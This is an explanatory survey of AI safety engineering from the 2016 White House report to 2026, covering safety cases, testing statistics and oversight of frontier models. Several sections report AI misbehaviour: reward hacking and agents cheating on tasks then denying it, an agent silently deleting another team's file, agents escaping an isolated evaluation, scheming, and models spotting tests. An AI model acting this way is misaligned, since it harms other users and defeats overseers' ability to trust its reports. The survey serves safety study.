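# Progress toward a mature field of AI safety engineering, from the 2016 White House report to 2026

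## What the 2016 report asked for and what it meant by a mature field

AI safety engineering is the practice of designing, testing and operating artificial intelligence (AI) systems so that their risk of harm is acceptably low and their makers can show it. It borrows from older work on aircraft, power plants and bridges. The Obama White House adopted the term in October 2016 in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI policy by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science across federal agencies. In Recommendation 19 of 23, the report urges AI professionals, safety professionals and their professional societies to work together to "continue progress toward a mature field of AI safety engineering".

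That is nearly the whole text of Recommendation 19, which names no agency, budget or deadline. By contrast, Recommendations 16 and 17 concern what federal agencies should do with their own AI systems and grants, and Recommendation 15 gives the Executive Office of the President until the end of the year to publish a study of jobs. Responses to the public consultation may explain why Recommendation 19 is less specific. According to the National Science and Technology Council, respondents generally thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable, and that agencies should adapt existing rules, such as those for motor vehicles, where AI made it necessary. The council's meaning of "mature" has to be inferred from the few pages around the recommendation.

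### Where the recommendation came from

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2016) put out a request for information that summer, with safety and control among its topics, and published the 161 replies in September. One came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society with more than 3,000 members. AAAI wrote that AI research had not always attended to the severe consequences of errors in high-stakes decisions, and it called for the creation of "a discipline of AI Safety Engineering" and for research money to support it. The council made a similar recommendation but did not call for funding, and it assumed the field was already under way. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had already used the term in the title of a 2013 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*.

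AAAI argued that the new discipline could learn from older ones because losing control of an AI system is "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". Other parts of the same reply are in tension with this strong claim. AAAI listed among the open research questions that modern AI systems keep learning after deployment, and that no system can model the full complexity of its surroundings. It added that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a program, has limits for software that adapts, plans and learns. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) is closer to these doubts than to AAAI's main claim. It says that some of general software safety engineering applies to AI, but that developers cannot rely on it alone.

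AAAI also noted that AI systems can make decisions faster, and over a much wider area, than people can monitor, as high-speed trading had already shown. It suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of these decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. It also suggested that AI could monitor other systems for anomalous behaviour and shut them down safely.

While replies were still coming in, Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh held a meeting on safety and control on 27 and 28 June, the second day jointly with the White House. The premise, according to the university's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), was that confidence in safety had become the main limit on the use of AI. The organisers gave the example of an autonomous car passing through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. They wanted the people who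 build AI to collaborate with those who apply it and those who work on assurance, which means producing and checking the evidence behind a safety claim. They also described a "window of opportunity" to build safety into AI design while the practice was still forming.

The programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) shows how far the organisers mixed the groups. The technical first day included Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, and Andrew Moore, the university's dean of computer science. The council later reported Moore's case for extensive testing. The public day ended with a panel on "Systems and Safety Engineering", where academics spoke alongside people from Uber and the car-parts maker ZF. These discussions gave the council its central theme, the need to connect AI methods meant for unpredictable settings with the wider field of safety engineering.

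### Justified confidence and the open world

The National Science and Technology Council began its passage on safety and control by saying that practitioners should not deploy a system unless they have "justified confidence" that it is safe and controllable, so that its use does not create an unacceptable risk of serious harm. The council also described the practitioner's job as generating the evidence that gives stakeholders this confidence, so a developer's own assurance is not enough. It did not say how much risk is acceptable or who should judge the evidence. An existing regulator can settle both questions for a car or an aircraft, but developers of unregulated products are left to judge their own work.

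The council saw the main obstacle as the move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world", where a system encounters objects and situations that its designers did not anticipate. This move is hard because of how practitioners build machine learning systems. They divide historical data into a training set and a test set, adjust the model's parameters to fit the first, and measure its accuracy on the second. Both sets come from the same collection, so a high score is good evidence of accuracy on similar cases but much weaker evidence about other cases. To show how strange the failures can be, the council noted that for many image-labelling models, researchers can construct pictures that look like random noise to a person but that the model labels, with high confidence, as a specific object.

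### Five problems and a cleaning robot

To illustrate the difficulty, the council reproduced a list from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. *Concrete Problems* covers accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer had an objective in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. It avoids superintelligence scenarios on the grounds that they invite imprecise speculation. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong, using an office-cleaning robot as its running example.

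A designer can write down the wrong objective by leaving things out. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, which is an example of a negative side effect. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room contains too many fragile things to list. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked at general penalties for changing the environment, and showed why each is harder than it sounds. The simplest penalises the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the present state of the world, s_i, and the initial state, s_0, but it would make the robot resist every change, including changes people make. A better penalty compares the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box.

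Another proposal penalises "empowerment", the most information, in bits, that the robot's choice of actions can carry about its future state. But bits measure precision of control and are a poor measure of impact. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because it is either pressed or not.

Reward hacking is also a fault in the objective. The objective does address what the designer cares about, but the system satisfies it through an unintended shortcut. A robot that earns reward when it sees no mess might switch off its camera, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide when people are around so that they cannot point out new messes.

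Scalable oversight concerns objectives that the designer can evaluate but that are impractical to evaluate often. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray phones. It could settle each case by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask about every object, so it has to extrapolate from a few answers and may do so badly.

The remaining two problems can arise even when the objective is right. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, so it must try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Safe exploration means keeping those trials from causing irreversible harm. For example, the robot may experiment with mopping strategies, but it must not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Distributional shift, the machine learning term for the council's open-world problem, occurs when a system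 works in conditions unlike those it was trained in. In the council's quotation, habits learned on factory floors become dangerous in an office; the current version of the paper reverses the two settings. Amodei and colleagues worried most about silent bad decisions, where nothing in the system's output shows that it cannot handle the situation.

The paper also gives reasons to expect all five to grow. Learning systems were becoming more autonomous and more entangled with their surroundings, which were themselves becoming more complex. A person can catch the error when a program only makes a recommendation, but a program that runs an industrial process may do harm before anyone can step in.

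The list quickly found support in industry. X, the research arm of Google's parent company, told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that these were the right technical challenges for developers to keep in mind. But the list locates each fault in the technical design process, so it largely leaves out the people who operate a system and the organisation that decides where to install it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five definitions with real deployments and looks for what such frameworks do not adequately address. A survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, published after the list and described as complementary in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, widened "safety" to include monitoring and systemic effects.

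### What older engineering has to teach

The National Science and Technology Council thought that people who had built aircraft, power plants, bridges and vehicles could teach AI practitioners how to verify and validate systems, build a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use), manage risk, and discuss that risk with stakeholders.

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a live outlet within reach of a wet mop. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a likely but minor harm, such as a broken vase, may pose a smaller risk than a very unlikely electrocution. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need in real use. Engineers keep the two apart because a system can meet its specification and still fail its users.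 If the cleaning robot's specification reads "no visible mess", a robot that throws a rug over the spill passes verification but leaves the floor dirty. Side effects and reward hacking are also faults in the specification, so checking the system against it more carefully will not help.

### Craft, commerce and engineering

The council wrote that the practice of AI in 2016 could be "as much art as science", relying in places on intuition and experiment where theory was missing. Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the same habit in a reply to the White House, reprinted in part in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. He observed that in data science it is often faster to build something and see what happens than to work out the result in advance. He thought this was useful at the time but unacceptable for very powerful systems.

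The council's picture of what should replace it came from software engineering. The council's footnote cites computer scientist Mary Shaw's *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software* (1990), which examined older engineering fields to see what software engineering might become. The council summarises a field's development in three stages. In the craft stage, talented amateurs work by intuition. In the commercial stage, skilled practitioners follow accepted rules of thumb, improve their products pragmatically and organise manufacture for sale. The mature stage adds rigorous methods and theory, and educated professionals to apply them.

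The summary omits the more useful part of Shaw's account, which explains what makes a field mature. Shaw's slides for a later talk, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, describe two causes. Commerce requires techniques of production and management, which bring order to craft. Commercial practice then creates problems that rules of thumb cannot solve, and these stimulate science. Much of that science begins as codification, when someone systematically writes down what good practitioners already do. A field becomes engineering once codified knowledge shapes design decisions and analysis of a design predicts how the finished product will behave, which lets ordinary people do work that once required a virtuoso.

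Her model case is bridge building. Roman builders learned from collapses and repairs, and did not deliberately use mathematics to determine a structure's size or shape. Builders from the Renaissance to the Industrial Revolution had rules about proportions and, later, new materials such as cast iron. The hardest step was finding the right basic concepts, especially force. Good theories of statics and of the strength of materials existed by about 1700, and tables of the properties of materials by 1750, but Shaw dates the formal analysis of a bridge structure to 1850. The Dee Bridge disaster of 1847, which she also includes, came well after the theory and just before its routine use in design. By the 2000s, Pennsylvania required its engineers to use software that automatically designs simple bridges with spans of 18 to 200 feet.

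Software engineering was itself not yet a mature field, Shaw argued in a 2015 talk reported in InfoQ's *Software* (2015). The term became widespread after a NATO conference in 1968, and Shaw calls it an aspiration at that date. In her view, the following decades produced many methods for managing projects but not the codified technical knowledge that engineering needs. She thought the need was greatest where systems run unattended and failure is catastrophic, as with self-driving cars. The council therefore set AI a standard taken from a discipline that, by the account of the council's own source, had not consistently met it after nearly half a century. AI systems are software too, so they also lack this knowledge. They present a further difficulty because, as the council noted, developers typically cannot extract a straightforward explanation of why a trained model works, which makes it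 hard to predict behaviour from design in Shaw's sense.

### The four marks of maturity

The council's description of the mature stage yields four marks by which to judge the field later. Read with Shaw's history, they come to this:

- more rigorous methods, so that practitioners rely on analysis where they once relied on intuition and rules of thumb;
- educated professionals, who learn a shared body of knowledge before they practise;
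- well-established theory, which allows an engineer to predict a system's properties from its design;
- greater specialisation of products, with different designs for different uses.

All four marks describe the field, not how much harm its products do. The council linked the two with the generalisation that mature fields more often produce systems that behave predictably, withstand faults and attacks, and do no harm. That is plausible, but the council offered no data for it, and the bridge example suggests a long delay between having a theory and benefiting from it. The first three marks bear fairly directly on safety. The fourth is unlike the others because it assumes that AI will come as a range of distinct products.

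In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council distinguished narrow AI, which handles specific applications such as translation or driving, from general AI, a notional system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and said in its covering letter that such machines were very unlikely within 20 years. It argued that long-term fears should have little effect on current policy, because nearly the same near-term policies were right whether or not the fears were justified. Many researchers wanted to discuss only short-term issues. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, recalls how often speakers at that summer's White House events insisted on this.

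In 2016, the council noted in a footnote that expert estimates of when general AI would arrive ranged from 2030 to centuries away. Ten years into the council's 20-year forecast, experts still disagree about the date.

The assumption about products matters whichever date proves right. An AI system inside a car or a medical device has a stated use, so engineers can list the hazards of that use and validate the system for it. Frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, have no single stated use. Their developers have to argue that they are safe across tasks users will choose later, which is a broader version of the open-world problem than the cleaning robot was meant to illustrate.

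## Safety cases and how far they carry over to AI

Frontier developers can argue that a model is safe by borrowing the safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The 2016 report recommended that AI practitioners learn this kind of argument from older engineering fields. The developer usually writes the safety case before a major decision, such as whether to license or deploy the system. A reviewer then examines it, and it goes to the decision-maker, perhaps a regulator or a board of directors.

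Test reports and checklists do part of what a safety case does. A test report records results but leaves readers to judge whether the tests were the right ones. A checklist records that the developer followed approved practices, but the product may still be dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that a safety case must concern outcomes and explain why its evidence is relevant and sufficient. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

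The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, in industries that had relied on detailed design rules to assure safety. Critics thought these rules gave developers too little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical research showing that they work better than design rules, and some critics think they give false assurance because a good case is hard to write and review.

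Writers of safety cases commonly separate claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something like a test result or an inspection record, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. In Goal Structuring Notation, these parts are drawn as a chart. Rectangles hold the claims, called goals, and parallelograms hold the strategies for breaking a goal into smaller ones. References to data or results go at the bottom. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

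Judging whether a system is "acceptably" safe requires a rule for when to stop reducing risk. Under British safety regulation, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible for the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. What counts as acceptable therefore depends on which precautions are available and what they cost.

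### A safety case for the cleaning robot

Suppose the manufacturer of the office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* wants to claim that the robot is acceptably safe to clean one particular office. An engineer lists the hazards, including a live socket within reach of the wet mop. To argue that the mop is unlikely to touch the socket and hurt someone, the engineer needs four smaller claims.

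| Sub-claim | Evidence | Argument connecting them |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects every socket its mop could reach | Results of detection tests | The sockets in the tests resemble those in the office |
| The robot keeps its mop 30 cm away from every socket it detects | Analysis of the control software, and trials on wet floors | The trials cover the speeds and floor surfaces of the office |
| If the mop touches a socket anyway, a safety switch cuts the current before anyone is hurt | An electrician's measurements of the switch | The switch works independently of the robot |
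| The office stays as the case describes it | A site survey, and instructions to staff about extension leads | Staff report changes, and each change triggers a new review |

The reasonable practicability rule then applies to the remaining risk. Plastic covers for unused sockets cost very little, so someone should fit them. Rewiring the building to raise every socket above mop height would reduce the risk slightly more, but probably at a grossly disproportionate cost.

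Suppose the manufacturer tested the socket detector only on factory floors, where it found every socket. The test report is accurate, and the checklist item "detector tested" can be ticked. But the argument in the first row of the table fails, because finding sockets in the factory is weak evidence that the detector will find them in the office. The factory's sockets might be large, brightly coloured and at waist height, while the office has small white ones near the floor and others under flaps in the carpet.

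The failure also undermines the next row, which covers only the sockets the robot detects. The robot could mop over an undetected floor socket while its control software works as specified. The safety switch, which the engineer intended as a backup, would then be the only protection.

In safety engineering, a defeater is a doubt that could undermine a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a way to record defeaters and lists "mismatches between the evidence scope and the claim" as one example. It recommends that writers give their reasons even when they dismiss a doubt, so that reviewers can check them. Here the manufacturer could answer the doubt by testing the detector in the office or by narrowing the top claim to factories.

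### Systems without a fixed use

A frontier model has no single setting that its developer can survey, as an engineer can survey the office where a robot will work, so the developer has no complete list of hazards to work through.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the difficulty to how developers make these models. Classical safety cases assume that engineers built the system to a specification, that its design stays largely fixed afterwards, and that the same input produces the same output. Frontier developers instead train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterwards what it can do. Its behaviour varies with the wording of a request and with the software around it. Many tasks have no agreed right answer to test against, so developers argue that the model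 is no worse than the person or system already doing the task, which may never have had a formal safety assessment.

These problems can also affect companies whose products have a defined use. Many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice, so the product's maker cannot keep the system as its safety case describes it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional company that makes robots that operate alongside people and wants a frontier AI agent to write its product code. Such a company could use a safety case for the model alone, called a component safety case, as part of its own argument. Frontier developers do not currently provide these, so even the maker of a robot with a single, well-understood job can have no good way to argue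 that the model it depends on is safe.

### Proposals for frontier models

The first detailed proposal came in March 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, confined the term to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. In their method, the developer

1. describes everything it intends to deploy, including the people and ordinary software around the models;
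2. turns "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the server;
3. justifies its assumptions about the setting;
4. divides the whole into subsystems;
5. assesses what each subsystem could do alone;
6. assesses what the subsystems could do together.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through four kinds of argument as models grew more powerful. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. To support this claim, testers work out how a catastrophe might happen, design stand-in tasks for the abilities it would require, and show that the model fails them even after being trained on them. Once a model is too capable for that, the developer can make a control argument, claiming that safeguards would stop the model or its users from causing a catastrophe. In a trustworthiness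 argument, the developer claims that the model would behave well even though it could do great harm. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have already earned trust. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and ability to scale to very powerful systems, and none received full marks on all three.

In October 2024 Buhl and colleagues described a safety case as having a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They also related safety cases to the safety frameworks that companies were already publishing, which are company-wide policies on which capabilities require which precautions. In their view, a developer must show both that it followed its framework and that following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

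Both papers offer sample thresholds. Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a deployment, while Buhl and colleagues use a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For a deployment lasting a year, the second threshold is 10,000 times stricter. Neither is a formal recommendation, but the size of the gap suggests that people working on frontier AI were still far from agreeing on what "acceptably safe" meant.

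Researchers later tried to fill in the arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a system trained through a debate game. Its case depends on four claims: that the system is good at the game, that being good at it implies being mostly honest, that the system will not become much less honest in use, and that the setting tolerates some errors. The sketch lists open research problems that must be solved before the argument is compelling.

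In January 2026, Lee and colleagues classified the components of AI safety cases into three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence. They also provided templates for assembling a case and patterns for recurring problems, such as reapproving a model after an update. This is codification in Mary Shaw's sense. However, their case study was a government system for evaluating tenders, which has one stated job and is therefore an easier test than a frontier model.

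### An outside review of a published case

In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argues that its frontier model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind claims that to cause such harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation. It uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

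Barrett and Bloomfield took part in an outside review of this case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the case as unusually explicit but could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The case covers "internal deployment" but does not define the term, which could mean deployment to a few teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also leaves "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.

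The reviewers then disputed the premise about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital led to 45 minutes of erroneous orders and a loss of more than $460 million. Neither failure required concealment, because someone with privileged access made a change and ordinary controls did not stop it. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike failure caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone, which is enough to disprove the premise.

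The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's chosen tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about real use. The evidence for the socket detector had the same weakness. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field and did not single out the company.

### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues doubt that the AI proposals deserve the authority that safety cases have in safety-critical industries. As they reconstruct it, the argument in the 2024 papers is that these industries use safety cases and have techniques that could transfer to frontier AI, so frontier developers should use safety cases too. The York researchers accept the history and share the aim, but argue that the conclusion follows only if the techniques really do transfer. They think AI researchers have adopted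 the name without much of the method.

In older industries, the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired, whereas AI safety cases mostly appear when a finished model is ready for deployment. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument. For a frontier model, those decisions might include changes to training that limit its knowledge of chemical or biological weapons. Buhl and colleagues mention cases that begin before development, and Clymer and colleagues say their method could extend to training decisions. Both papers focus on deployment, however, so the objection about timing is largely fair.

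Feakins and colleagues also found claims that rest on evidence with no argument connecting the two. In their example, a published template for showing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks, the claim that the system poses "no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on test results. This matters because the missing step was the one that failed in the cleaning robot example. But the fault lies in that template, since Buhl and colleagues' definition already requires an explanation of why the evidence is sufficient.

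The last departure is to narrow hazards to catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal that a developer gives a model becomes a hazard only once it could cost billions of dollars, and who decides. A model that flatters its users may cause psychological harm without approaching such a threshold. Clymer and colleagues had already said that their definition is specific to their paper and that others could write safety cases about harms such as bias. The critics' own worked example also focuses on catastrophes, since its top claim is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact".

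They are less convincing on how much risk to accept. They note that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the risk would appear infinite, and they suggest that the British rule eases this problem. It is hard to see how, because no precaution is grossly disproportionate when the possible loss is infinite.

The objections weaken the analogy with aviation and nuclear power more than the safety case method itself. Structured claims, notation and outside review have already carried over to AI to some extent, and Feakins and colleagues want to improve AI safety cases rather than abandon them.

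### Effects on developers' reasoning

Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to build an argument for safety may start looking for reasons to believe its conclusion.

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that safety cases could encourage motivated reasoning, but says they could also help by making researchers state their assumptions. It quotes Clymer, who expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking. Working on safety cases drew his attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper case is itself a way of gathering evidence throughout development. That reply works only for developers who start early, so Greenblatt's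 objection still applies to a case written in the last week before a launch.

To counter the authors' confirmation bias, the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy. Clymer and colleagues had proposed "risk cases", written arguments that a system is dangerous, for evaluators to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

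AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because it can now write documents that appear coherent even if no one responsible understands the system. Barrett and colleagues therefore want decision-makers to make a short case that their own understanding is adequate, backed by tests of whether they can explain, predict and challenge the main argument. They designed such tests but had not yet tried them on anyone.

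### Boundaries and harm for capable agents

A safety case must also define the boundary of the system it covers. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers who apply the method to advanced AI run into unsolved scientific questions. Agent foundations is the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals. Engineers normally draw the boundary around the parts they control. They may draw it too tightly and miss risks that are their responsibility, or too widely and have to answer for things they cannot affect. They also assume particular operating conditions and usually consider intended use rather than attack. Definitions of harm vary as well.

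For the cleaning robot, the boundary between system and environment is roughly its casing. A capable agent can write programs, use other people's computers and pass work to other agents, so its actions can move the boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A safety case that treated outside computers as part of the environment, beyond the agents' reach, would have been wrong on a critical point.

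The method from Clymer and colleagues partly answers Long's challenge, because the developer must show that the boundary holds by defending claims such as "the weights will not leave the server." The question of harm remains. A developer can list outcomes it already fears, but Long's challenge also covers those that nobody has thought to define.

### What developers require and publish

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes moving the decision earlier by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI had just paused training of its latest models after reports of agents reaching sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

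*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes how a safety case should be reviewed once it is written. Someone who did not write the case looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk independently and sets out both in a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to check it. OpenAI should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem threatens to invalidate the case.

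These guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, although a safety case that begins with reinforcement learning still misses earlier choices about design and data. They go further than the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. The framework's risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and only in some cases those it uses internally. The dissenting report directly addresses Greenblatt's concern, and the separate vetoes let the most cautious reviewer stop a run. The guidelines do not settle Long's questions about boundaries and harm. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

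The new review depends on staff feeling free to write a dissenting report. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, one of whom had co-led its safety case programme, question whether staff still feel free to dissent. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the abrupt dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only one side of a dispute.

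Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their safety frameworks by the time Feakins and colleagues wrote. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, sets critical capability levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. Outside reviewers pointed out that harm from a combination of these, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming, does not fit any single category. Anthropic publishes risk reports on possible sabotage by its models. The evaluation organisation METR has reviewed at least two of them, a pilot from summer 2025 and a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

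Some critics think that even well-run safety cases would be the wrong basis for deciding how fast to develop AI. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a rule under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it fails. He argues that this rule would act too late, because thieves could steal a dangerous model or the methods behind it before deployment. He also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous.

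If Westover is right about the theory, auditors who applied the traditional burden of proof would have to reject every such model. He expects commercial pressure to make them approve weak cases, which would legitimize dangerous development. He favors immediate legal limits on AI progress while researchers develop a science of risk assessment.

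## What tests, proofs, operating records and audits can show

Anyone deciding whether an AI system is safe has to rely mostly on test results. At the 2016 workshop in Pittsburgh, Andrew Moore argued that AI algorithms were too opaque for people to rule out bad behaviour by inspecting them, so the best available method was to list many bad outcomes and build specialised tests for each.

The National Science and Technology Council illustrated Moore's point with a photo-captioning model that labelled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla". The developers had tested the model and found it accurate on a high percentage of photos, but a high average can hide a rare and very offensive error. The council thought that tests aimed at human faces, with people checking the captions, could have prevented this one. Testers can also use invented inputs to try situations that may never come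 up naturally. Moore's method still depends on somebody thinking of the bad outcome beforehand.

### How much a clean run of tests proves

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians treat a value of p as implausible if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest plausible p therefore solves

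(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the system fails no more than 3 times in 10,000. If people use it a million times a day, it could still fail as many as 300 times a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure.

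A developer would need 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe to show from operating experience alone that a model met Buhl and colleagues' annual threshold of one in ten million. Safety cases for frontier models therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the tests behind an inability argument.

The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. It also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated,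 compared with 2% of the rest. Testing such agents one at a time would give a low value of p that did not apply to teams, where failures are also not independent.

### Measuring how often agents cheat

The cleaning robot that hid messes illustrated reward hacking, which testers can now measure in commercial models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the test items private so that developers do not train on them.

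*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

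| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

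Google DeepMind's models cheated in 8.0% to 62.8% of runs, so a good result for one model is poor evidence about another from the same developer. The order near the top is less certain, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even the best rate would mean 8,000 cheats a day if it held across a million real tasks a day.

Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties don't show that the figures are wrong. Other testers can check the pattern, but not easily while the test items stay private.

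*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A cheating rate depends on both the model and the tasks.

How much cheating is found also depends on who or what is looking for it. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, used an AI tool to search old evaluation records and had people confirm each case of successful cheating they reported. Human confirmation removes false alarms, but the evaluators warned that the tool could still miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, but agents may still find others.

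### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car on a test track, a language model may well behave better because it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them to tell the two apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

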